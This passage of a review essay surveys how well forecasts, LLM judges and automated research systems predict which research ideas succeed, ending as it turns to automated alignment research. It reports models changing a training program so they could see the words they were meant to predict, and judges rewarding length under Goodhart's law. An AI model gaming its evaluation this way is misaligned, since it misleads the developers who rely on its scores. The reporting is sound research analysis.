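The table shows what this would mean for someone who ranks 100 ideas and executes only the first:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation (*r*) | Expected outcome of the top-ranked idea, in standard deviations above average | Chance that it is among the ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 64% | 0.43 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.9 | 79% |

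Even 64% accuracy would be useful, since it would quadruple the chance of picking one of the ten best ideas. But the published accuracies may not hold for a shortlist. Wen and colleagues compared methods from the same paper, often a new method and an established baseline, while a shortlist contains only untested ideas. Many of these may be variations on one another, with small differences in outcome. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to produce shortlists, but didn't measure how well it would do this.

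Bansal and colleagues similarly estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would, on average, achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. This estimate also comes from a bell-curve model, not from having Opus 5.5 choose from a large pool. Real outcomes may include a few very large successes, which forecasters could miss even if they rank ordinary ideas well, just as the laypeople missed the best flu message. Some automated research systems already use predictions like these to decide which experiments to run, which is a more practical test.

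### Outcome forecasts and novelty ratings on the same ideas

None of these studies tests whether outcome forecasts predict results better than novelty ratings of the same ideas do. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses for both novelty and probability, but nobody tested the hypotheses. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores ideas by whether later papers took them up and separately computes each idea's distance from earlier papers. That score doesn't measure whether an idea worked, and a vague idea can score well by matching many later papers.

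The 43-project study comes closest to comparing expected effectiveness with novelty as a predictor, because it collected both scores for each idea. Among the eight ideas with published scores, effectiveness after execution had a correlation of 0.23 with expected effectiveness and −0.36 with novelty. Eight ideas are too few to show which score is the better predictor.

A larger comparison could easily start with the ideas from Si and colleagues' research that Wen and colleagues used. Reviewers have already rated those ideas for novelty, so someone could check whether the ratings or the system's predictions better matched the results. The sample would still be small. Researchers would need to execute roughly 160 ideas to have an 80% chance of showing that forecasts predict outcomes better than novelty ratings do. That figure holds if the true correlation with outcomes is 0.3 for forecasts and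 0.05 for novelty ratings, and if the two scores are as closely related to each other as novelty and expected effectiveness were in the 2024 ideation study.

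## Language models as judges of novelty and soundness

Paying experts to rate every idea is expensive, so developers of automated research systems usually ask a large language model (LLM) instead. They need to test separately whether the LLM judge's scores agree with those of experts and whether they predict how the ideas turn out. Agreement isn't enough, since experts' own novelty ratings predicted little in the 43-project study. A judge could also disagree with experts because it predicts outcomes better than they do.

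### How an LLM judge scores an idea

To use a language model as a judge, a developer writes a prompt that gives it a role, a definition of novelty and a format for the answer. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tests several such prompts. The standard one gives the model the role of a senior reviewer for a leading AI conference. It defines novelty to include new concepts, non-trivial combinations and extensions to unexplored problems, and warns against giving credit for stringing common methods together. The model writes its reasoning and then a verdict.

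A pointwise judge gives each idea its own score or yes-or-no verdict, while a pairwise judge picks the more novel of two ideas. Because the order of the ideas can influence the choice, Sternlicht and colleagues had the judge compare each pair six times, three times in each order. The idea with more votes won, and an even split counted as a tie.

Some judges also search the literature. In the version Sternlicht and colleagues tested, a model lists the idea's main contributions and writes five search queries. The judge then reads the idea alongside the abstract of the best match for each query.

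### Agreement on scores and reasons

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested language models as judges of novelty using RINoBench, their collection of 1,381 expert-rated ideas. The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when its reviewers still scored novelty. They kept only papers whose novelty scores differed by at most one point, averaged the scores and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. Seven models, including the one that had condensed the papers, scored the novelty of 277 of these ideas and justified their scores. For each idea, they were given about 25 related abstracts.

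The models' justifications covered 86–90% of the expert reviewers' points about what was already known and 75–86% of their points about what was new. Few of the models' claims lacked support in the idea or the abstracts.

The scores were much worse. Schopf and Färber used macro F1, which measures how accurately a model identifies each of the five levels of novelty and gives every level equal weight. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100, below the score of about 18.5 expected from picking levels at random. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas at the lowest level. The models' ratings were off by about one point on average. Even the best models had an average error of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.86 that would result from answering 3 for every idea.

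Most of the models' answers were 3 or 4, so the models could give sensible reasons and still fail to distinguish a minor variation from a major departure. However, neither measure shows whether the models ranked the ideas in roughly the right order, which matters more to someone choosing among them.

A newer model agreed better with human raters, though on a small sample. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and three PhD students rate 20 generated ideas on the same 1 to 5 scale. The model's ratings correlated with the students' average at 0.68 for novelty relative to the papers the idea generator had read, and at 0.50 for novelty relative to the wider literature. With 20 ideas, the interval for the second figure runs from about 0.08 to 0.77. The students and the model also read the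 same 13 papers for each idea, which removes a common reason for disagreement. Bao and colleagues, who gave their judges no such help, found weaker agreement between untrained models and scientists.

### Small changes to the prompt

A judge that agrees with experts under one prompt may disagree with them under another. Sternlicht and colleagues began with 154 ICLR 2026 submissions that had scored near the top of their field and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each with a less novel idea on a similar topic. In one set of pairs, the weaker idea came from a rejected paper whose reviewers had disputed its novelty. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the weaker idea, given only the name of the research area. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs from the second set without knowing the sources, including 25 that a leading judge had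 got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

The table covers three of the six judges and shows how often each picked the human idea over the generated one. Ties count as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

| Question in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which idea is more novel, according to detailed criteria? | 57.1% | 88.0% | 80.5% |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not. Which was novel? | 66.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% |
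| Reviewers judged one idea more novel. Which one? | 44.2% | 86.7% | 62.7% |
| Which idea is novel? | 44.5% | 86.0% | 45.8% |

The second and fourth prompts differ mainly in whether they mention the reviewers' verdict, but GPT-5.4 gave different answers to them on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of the two answers must be wrong on each of those pairs, whether or not the labels are right. The change had much less effect on Opus 4.6, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another.

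A score of 100% also doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 can recognise novelty perfectly. The model was told that conference reviewers had admired one of the ideas, so it may have looked for signs of an accepted paper. Similarly, all six judges scored between 80% and 87% on pairs of human ideas with the standard prompt, but they could have done so by recognising weak papers, because the less novel papers also had very low overall ratings.

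The usual remedies helped little. Literature search improved some judges by up to 16 percentage points, made no difference to others, and sometimes did harm. One judge first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as reviewers had, but reversed its rating after the search returned separate papers on each concept. A newer model with unlimited searches cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and did worse. Sternlicht and colleagues' cheapest prompt was also more accurate than two specialised novelty checks, one of them from The AI Scientist.

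These problems also affect claims that one idea generator is more novel than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of stronger and weaker models, changing the judge's prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer could therefore report a large gain in novelty that depends on how the prompt is worded.

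### Shared errors and writing style

Averaging several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found two judges that both disagreed with experts in the same direction. The team reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. They then gave models the earlier papers that had influenced each one and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two experts who didn't know the sources compared the authors' question with the best of five from GPT-5.5, and judged which was less obvious:

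| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' figures alone don't prove that they favoured machine-written questions, because if all six questions were equally good, the best of GPT-5.5's five would beat the authors' one 83% of the time by chance. But both experts preferred the authors' question more often, even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts.

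The format affected the ratings here too. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they scored the questions separately, and in 49.1% when they saw them together.

The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the questions on this directly, and its ratings supported the complaint. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means closely tied to one source, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and each model's best questions averaged at least 1.00. Gemini could evidently detect the weakness, but its novelty ratings didn't reflect it enough. Asking a model judge specific questions may therefore produce more useful answers than a general request for a novelty score.

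Language-model judges also respond to style, as human grant reviewers may. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 600 ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the claims grander or more confident. Others removed substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail. When the team ranked the ideas by score, rewriting changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. People who checked a sample of the rewrites found that 93.1% had kept their scientific content, so a few of the ranking changes may have been justified.

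The judges were also poor at recognising substance. Four general-purpose models gave the more substantial of two versions a higher score only 50.4% of the time, with ties counted as failures. One small model lowered this average by succeeding in only 14% of cases; the other three averaged 62%. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style raised the overall figure only to 55.1%. Using a separate model trained to identify each idea's style and alert the judge to it raised the figure to 75.9%. The judges were mostly modest open models, so leading models may be less influenced by confident wording.

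### HindSight and later publications

Agreement with experts says nothing about outcomes. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, compared a judge's ratings with what other researchers later published, in five steps:

1. The model Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For 100 of them, it started from an existing paper and searched for related work from before June 2023. For the other 100, it received only the name of the topic.
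2. Jiang collected 27,589 papers on the same topics from June 2023 to December 2025.
3. A program converted the ideas and papers into embeddings and found the 20 papers closest to each idea. A paper counted as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96.
4. Each paper received an impact score of 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*. Here *c* is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if not.
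5. Each idea received the impact score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas from 1 to 10. These are the rank correlations between its ratings and the HindSight scores:

| Judge's rating | Ideas with literature search | Ideas without search |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.291 | −0.140 |
| Expected impact | −0.225 | −0.150 |
| Feasibility | 0.252 | 0.006 |
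| Overall | −0.075 | −0.124 |

The correlation for novelty is statistically significant among ideas written with a literature search (interval about −0.46 to −0.10) but not among the others (about −0.33 to 0.06). The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the scoring method would produce a negative correlation between novelty ratings and scores even with a perfect judge, because an idea can score only if it resembles work that others later published, and most published work stays close to earlier work. Suppose half the ideas are conventional and 70% of them match a later paper, while the other half are original and 40% of them match. A perfect judge's novelty ratings would have a correlation of −0.30 with whether an idea found a match, even if every idea would have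 worked equally well.

Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research trends. But the bias makes HindSight a poor test of novelty ratings, because originality lowers the score by construction. It could also explain the positive correlation for feasibility, since feasible ideas tend to stay close to existing methods.

The scores also contain little information about how influential the matching papers were. The median score for ideas written with a literature search was 0.403. A paper at a leading conference scores 0.4 before its citations are counted, so nearly all of a typical match's score came from its venue.

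There is probably some leakage as well. Llama 3.3's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it could have included some of the "future" papers. Jiang's main example of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023. The model may have reproduced the method from its training data instead of predicting it.

Nobody executed any of the 200 ideas, so the study can't show whether ideas with high novelty ratings work less well. A more direct test would compare LLM judges' ratings of the original proposals from the 43-project study with the execution scores. It would cost little, but the judges would have to be models trained before the results appeared.

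### SoundnessBench

A language model judge might be more useful for checking whether an experiment can test its hypothesis, which depends less on knowing the whole literature. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 proposals that a language model extracted from ICLR submissions, leaving out the results. They labelled 641 as high in soundness and 458 as low, based on the conference reviewers' scores for the full papers. They excluded papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers.

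Twelve models classified each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt described weak and strong proposals, while the strict one told the model to choose "low" unless the evidence for rigour was clear. These are the averages, with two of the models for comparison:

| | Low-soundness proposals passed | High-soundness proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% |
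| Average, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% |

The strict prompt mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, and it made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal. Opus 4.6, however, rejected many more of the weak proposals and still passed two-thirds of the sound ones.

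The effect of these error rates on a research group depends on how many of its ideas are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound. At the average error rates, the standard prompt would pass about 18 of them and 59 unsound ones, raising the share of sound proposals only from 20% to 24%. The strict prompt would pass seven sound proposals and 16 unsound ones, a share of 31%. A group that can execute only 20 projects would do better with the strict prompt, while a group whose priority is to avoid missing good ideas would do better with the standard one.

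The labels come from reviewers, so this is mainly another test of whether the models agree with reviewers. The reviewers had also read the full papers, and a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of the method. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the models' leniency.

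We calculate from the published percentages that these researchers passed about 8% of the proposals that conference reviewers had labelled low in soundness and 58% of those labelled high. On the same proposals, GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt passed 27% and 56%. The researchers therefore recognised about as many sound proposals as the model did, with far fewer false approvals. They still rejected 42% of the proposals that reviewers had found sound, perhaps because some of the evidence for soundness appears only in the full paper.

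The models did detect blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to subtle flaws. Larger models were not necessarily stricter. In one family, under the standard prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model rejected 31.0% of weak proposals, while the 35-billion-parameter model rejected 19.2%.

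### Uses that the evidence supports

An LLM judge is most useful when a person can check its answer. If it finds an earlier paper with the same idea, a researcher can read the paper and drop the idea. If it finds nothing, the idea may still be old. The judge can also point out specific flaws, such as an experiment that doesn't test the hypothesis. Because strict judges reject many sound proposals, sending the proposals it flags back for revision is safer than discarding them automatically.

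A judge can also help with rough sorting when there are far more ideas than anyone can execute. The developer should first test it on ideas from the same generator, since accuracy on human papers doesn't carry over to generated ideas. The developer can also show the judge each pair in both orders, and try a second reasonable prompt, to see how many of its choices are stable. Experts can then review the ideas whose ranking changes.

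The evidence doesn't support using a single novelty score to decide which ideas to execute or to claim that one system is more creative than another. Using the score as a training reward is riskier because of Goodhart's law: the model may learn to raise its score without producing more novel ideas. No one has shown that an LLM judge's novelty scores predict experimental results. Models that forecast those results directly have a better record, so they are more useful to a developer who wants to know which ideas will work.

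## Automated research systems that test their own ideas

An automated research system can build an idea and test whether it works, which a reviewer of a proposal can't do. Many systems still also score ideas for novelty. Some use the score to filter ideas before any experiment, some use it as a reward when training the model that writes the ideas, and some report it as their main result.

The AI Scientist filters its ideas for novelty. In the version that starts from a human-supplied program, Yamada and colleagues have a language model rate each of its ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then runs up to ten rounds of literature searches on each idea to decide whether to discard it. This avoids repeating known experiments, but nobody learns whether a discarded idea would have worked.

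The Night Science system uses an LLM's judgement of whether an idea has precedents as a training reward, so its training favours ideas that the LLM considers new, whether or not they work.

### Novelty as the headline result

*IdeaScientist*, which researchers at Meta and several universities released in October 2026, describes a system that only writes proposals. It receives a problem and a challenge that existing methods fail to meet. One agent finds the shared property that makes those methods fail, a second searches other fields for a mechanism that solved a similar challenge, and a third writes the proposal.

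The developers trained each agent on a judge's scores, which did not include novelty. The main part of the reward had three equal components: an LLM's rating of qualities such as specificity and feasibility, agreement with a human-written paper on the same problem, and overlap with that paper's citations. They had removed the experimental results from the human-written papers, so the training contained no information about which methods had worked.

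The developers also tried a reward based on whether a judge rated each part of an idea better than its human counterpart. The reward rose to about 0.83 and then repeatedly collapsed, while the ideas became longer and more elaborate. They suspect that the judge was rewarding length regardless of substance, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

Novelty does dominate the headline result. An LLM judge scored proposals for 277 problems, and the overall score is the average of a novelty score and a quality score. The table compares the trained system with DeepScientist, running on the same underlying model, and with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running on a stronger one:

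| | Novelty against all papers | Novelty against papers before 2026 | Borrows from another field | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaScientist | 67.3 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| DeepScientist | 57.6 | 58.5 | 15.2 | 77.5 | 60.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 17.0 | 85.5 | 68.7 |

The novelty score is the average of the first three columns. It accounts for 12.5 of the 14.0 points by which IdeaScientist beats DeepScientist, and the third column alone accounts for 9.3. That column, which the developers call "in-domain novelty", is the share of proposals that pass a yes-or-no test of whether they adapt a mechanism from a different problem. IdeaScientist has an agent instructed to do this, so its high score is more evidence that the agent follows its instructions than that the ideas are new.

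Claude Code scored higher than IdeaScientist on quality and on the other two novelty measures. It is behind overall only because of the third column, and would lead by about three points without it.

People also compared some of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They significantly preferred IdeaScientist's proposals to those of every outside system running on the same model except DeepScientist. DeepScientist normally runs experiments, but here the developers told it to stop once it had a proposal. Nobody executed any system's ideas, so the comparison can't show which system's ideas work best.

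*ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals by GPT-5.5 as "novel-but-empty" because automated judges rated them high for novelty but much lower for quality. This study, too, evaluated the proposals without executing them.

### From ideas to experiments

Si, Yang and colleagues instead judged ideas by measured results in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (ICML 2026), which covers two problems. The pre-training problem is to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of prediction error as quickly as possible. The post-training problem is to make an existing model better at mathematics than GRPO can in a fixed time. GRPO is a common method of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

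The system turns ideas into results in four steps:

1. A language model reads the baseline program and writes a batch of ideas in ordinary English.
2. A coding model drafts ten sets of code changes for each idea. If a draft doesn't fit the baseline program, the model can revise it up to twice. The system keeps the first draft that fits.
3. A scheduler finds free GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.
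4. The GPUs run the experiments, and the system returns the scores and logs as execution feedback.

Si and colleagues used this feedback to guide an evolutionary search, which repeatedly builds on the best ideas so far. The first round consisted entirely of new ideas. In the next round, half the ideas were variants that combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the other half, the model saw a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The share of variants grew in later rounds. After ten rounds, the best results were:

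| | Accuracy on mathematics problems | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human solution for mathematics came from students in a Stanford class who had worked on the same problem. The pre-training record came from a public leaderboard, and the search fell far short of it. Feedback still helped, as three rounds of search with GPT-5 found a better pre-training idea than the best of an equal number of ideas written without feedback.

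The best post-training idea came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that GRPO worked better here with two of its standard components removed, and then carefully tuned the settings. A reviewer would probably have rated this idea low on novelty, so a novelty filter might have discarded it before it was tested.

The pre-training results are some evidence on whether more ambitious ideas are riskier. An LLM sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code. The table gives the prediction error after 25 minutes of training, so lower is better, and the baseline is 3.255:

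| Model | Settings only, average | Settings only, best | New code, average | New code, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, ideas that needed new code did worse on average than ideas that only changed settings, but the best of them matched or slightly beat the best change of settings. We would expect this pattern if bolder ideas fail more often but sometimes produce larger gains. However, the models also wrote far more ideas that needed new code. Claude Opus 4.5 made about 730 attempts with new code and 70 with settings, and the larger number of attempts would by itself tend to make the best result better. Needing new code is also only a rough measure of novelty.

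Success in these experiments didn't mean that an idea was new. Si and colleagues did not measure novelty, and several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had not searched for.

### Why reinforcement learning favoured simple ideas

Si and colleagues also used the results to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to write better ideas. The reward for each idea was its score after execution, or zero if its code failed.

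On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not improve. Even the final average is below the baseline's accuracy of 0.48, because ideas that failed to run count as zero. We calculate that the whole increase could have come from more ideas running successfully. If every working idea had matched the baseline, a rise in the share of working ideas from 53% to 71% would have produced the same increase.

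On the pre-training problem, the model's ideas became more alike. At the start, 51 of its 128 ideas either replaced one standard component with another or averaged several saved versions of a model. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 did. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* calls these "safe, simple ideas" in its summary for general readers.

Si and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's written reasoning, which became shorter as training went on. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated. Suppose a simple idea runs 90% of the time and scores 0.49, an ambitious one runs 20% of the time and scores 0.65, and ideas that fail to run score 0. The simple idea averages 0.44 and the ambitious one 0.13, so training favours the simple one. But in a batch of 128 ambitious ideas, about 26 would run and score higher than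 any simple idea.

This problem comes from rewarding the average when the aim is to find the best idea. Si and colleagues suggest adding a novelty score to the reward, which might keep the ideas more varied. They tested a penalty for similar ideas but saw no clear gain and stopped early. A novelty reward would also bring back the risk of rewarding ideas that only sound new.

### How many ideas succeed

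*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published count of ideas from an automated research system. The system worked on three problems: finding which agent in a team caused a failure, making language models generate text faster, and detecting text written by AI. It proposed about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 beat the existing method.

DeepScientist chose what to test with an LLM reviewer, which had access to the system's earlier findings. The reviewer scored each idea from 0 to 100 for utility, quality and exploration value, which is higher for less familiar directions. The system then tested the idea with the highest

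priority = *w*₁ × utility + *w*₂ × quality + *κ* × exploration value.

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ favour ideas that look promising, and *κ* controls how much the system explores.

These scores seem to have helped the system choose ideas. Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems and found a success rate of practically zero. If the random ideas had succeeded as often as the ones the system chose (1.9%), about six of the 300 would have worked. But the comparison tests the three scores together, so it can't show whether the exploration score, the one closest to novelty, helped or hurt.

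Experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped because of coding errors, so those failures are weak evidence about the ideas. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 ideas were properly tested, and nearly 5% of those succeeded.

The 21 successes also differ greatly in size. The best method for finding the agent at fault raised accuracy from 16.7% to 47.5% in one setting, while the best method for generating text was only 1.9% faster than the existing one.

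Success rates from different systems are hard to compare because each system defines success in its own way:

| System | Tested | Successes | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | About 1,100 ideas | 21 | Beating the existing method |
| CodeScientist | Hundreds of experiments | 6 | At least minimally sound and incrementally novel |
| DeepQuest | 42 tasks | 40 | A possible new discovery or an extension of a known finding |

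*CodeScientist* (2025) reports 19 discoveries, but only six passed external review, a code check and attempts at replication. Counting all 19 would have made its yield about three times as high. *DeepQuest* (2026) describes a system for Alzheimer's research with a 95% success rate, but that rate includes findings that are still candidates.

### What peer review showed

Yamada and colleagues had reviewers at a conference workshop judge three finished papers by The AI Scientist. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. Only one of the three AI papers succeeded. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it in the top 45%. The team withdrew it after review, as planned.

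This shows that an AI system can produce a paper that reviewers find acceptable for a workshop, but not how often, because people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking that the code worked. Even among papers selected this way, one success in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

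Acceptance also doesn't show that anyone could reproduce the result or would want to use it, and the accepted paper reported a negative result.

Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and found that it gave higher scores to papers written with newer models. On papers from 2025, it matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, with a balanced accuracy of 66%. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers at an earlier conference. The higher scores for newer models may reflect better research, or papers that look more like the ones the automated reviewer tends to accept.

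DeepScientist's papers show that reviewers' scores and measured results can diverge. The system developed three detectors of AI-written text, each more accurate than the last. Three human reviewers gave the corresponding papers average ratings of 5.00, 5.67 and 4.33, with the lowest rating going to the paper on the most accurate detector. The reviewers praised the ideas' novelty but gave that paper only 1.67 out of 4 for soundness, so they may have had good reason to doubt its evidence.

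*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) proposes a different test. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. Because they have already done the research, they should be able to tell a real advance from a merely plausible one more easily than an ordinary reviewer could.

### Models tend to have the same kinds of ideas

Even if a system could rate each idea's novelty perfectly, it could still produce hundreds of ideas of the same type. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan looked at whole collections of ideas instead of judging them one at a time. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine language models each read the titles and abstracts of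 those works and proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified every idea by the gap it addressed and the kind of method it used.

| | Human papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main motive is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Two ideas picked at random both connect separate lines of work 1.5% of the time if they come from human papers, and between 22% and 41% of the time if they come from a language model. Human researchers more often replaced one part of a method or separated two things that others had treated together.

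Chen and colleagues found that extended reasoning made the models' ideas less varied. It raised the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't increase variety. The models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea from the same sources, so using several models may add less variety than a developer expects.

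The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas came from published papers and had been through months of experiments and revision, while the models had one attempt and no experimental results to draw on. Human proposals collected before any testing might have looked more like the models' ideas.

More recently, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models' ideas matched the problems and motivations of human papers many times more often than they matched the papers' methods or research plans. Models therefore seem to propose problems similar to those researchers study, but different ways of studying them.

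Reviewers who rate ideas one at a time can easily miss this clustering. The first proposal to connect two research areas may deserve an 8 for novelty, and so may the fiftieth if nobody has connected its two areas before. But a team that executes the 50 highest-rated ideas would mostly test one strategy, and if that strategy tends to fail, so will most of the projects. A better procedure would compare each idea with the others in the batch as well as with the literature, and limit how many of one type are executed.

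### Limits of execution feedback

Executing an idea gives much better evidence of whether it works than a novelty score does, but it takes a lot of computation. DeepScientist used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 950 for each success, and Weng and colleagues estimate that testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken more than 100,000 GPU-hours. We calculate that the reinforcement learning on the pre-training problem could have used up to 29,000 GPU-hours, since each round ran as many as 128 experiments, each on eight GPUs for 25 minutes.

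*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that generated only about ten ideas to find one that worked, and notes that many academic laboratories can't afford large-scale testing. Weng and colleagues consider mass testing impractical for now in fields such as drug synthesis, where each experiment is expensive.

A system can also raise its score without solving the problem. While Si and colleagues were developing the pre-training task, models several times changed the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the evaluation settings and made the program predict one word at a time. For the mathematics problem, they kept the scoring code where the coding model couldn't change it. These measures stop only the kinds of cheating that the developers foresee.

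Honest results can also be too high. Si and colleagues chose the best of 500 post-training ideas by accuracy on one set of problems and reported that same accuracy, 69.4%, which probably includes some luck. They also did not test whether the best ideas work on larger models or other data.

The result depends on the coding model as well as the idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 implemented ideas from Sonnet 4.5. A system that gives failed code a score of zero would rate many of these ideas as worthless because of the model that implemented them. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably fail less often, but the most unusual ideas may still be the hardest to implement.

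Short tests particularly disadvantage ideas that take a long time to show results. A 25-minute experiment can't show the value of a method that needs a larger model, new data or several rounds of revision. The evolutionary search built variants only from ideas that had beaten the baseline, so it would not have built on a promising idea with a poor first result. Since highly novel papers tend to take years to attract citations, short tests may be biased against some of the ideas that novelty ratings are supposed to protect. A team could reserve part of its budget for developing a few such ideas further, but it would need to choose them based on something other than early results.

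Mathematics avoids several of these problems, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. If the proof passes and the formal statement means what the author intended, the theorem is true, no matter how novel a reviewer finds the argument. An automated system can therefore learn from correct proofs without relying on a judge's opinion or a noisy experiment. But the check doesn't show whether the theorem matters. A system could prove thousands of new facts about arithmetic that no mathematician would ever use, so someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

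## Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and developers have begun to hand some of it to AI agents. Some alignment problems have measurable outcomes, so an agent can try an idea and see within hours whether it helped. Novelty ratings are least necessary for these problems. Other problems, such as determining whether a very capable model is hiding its aims, may have no test except human judgement. Evaluators may be tempted to rely on novelty ratings for these, and a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

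### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems of the measurable kind in August 2026. They included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, the team chose a small open model that clearly showed it. The agents then looked for a way to train the failure out, in five steps:

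1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and each other's results. Each proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it.
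5. The score goes on a shared leaderboard, and the agent starts on its next idea.

This continues for up to 48 hours. Each failure has between three and five benchmarks, and the score on each is the closed fraction, the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Suppose a method has these results on three benchmarks where a perfect score is 1:

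| Benchmark | Before | After | Closed fraction |
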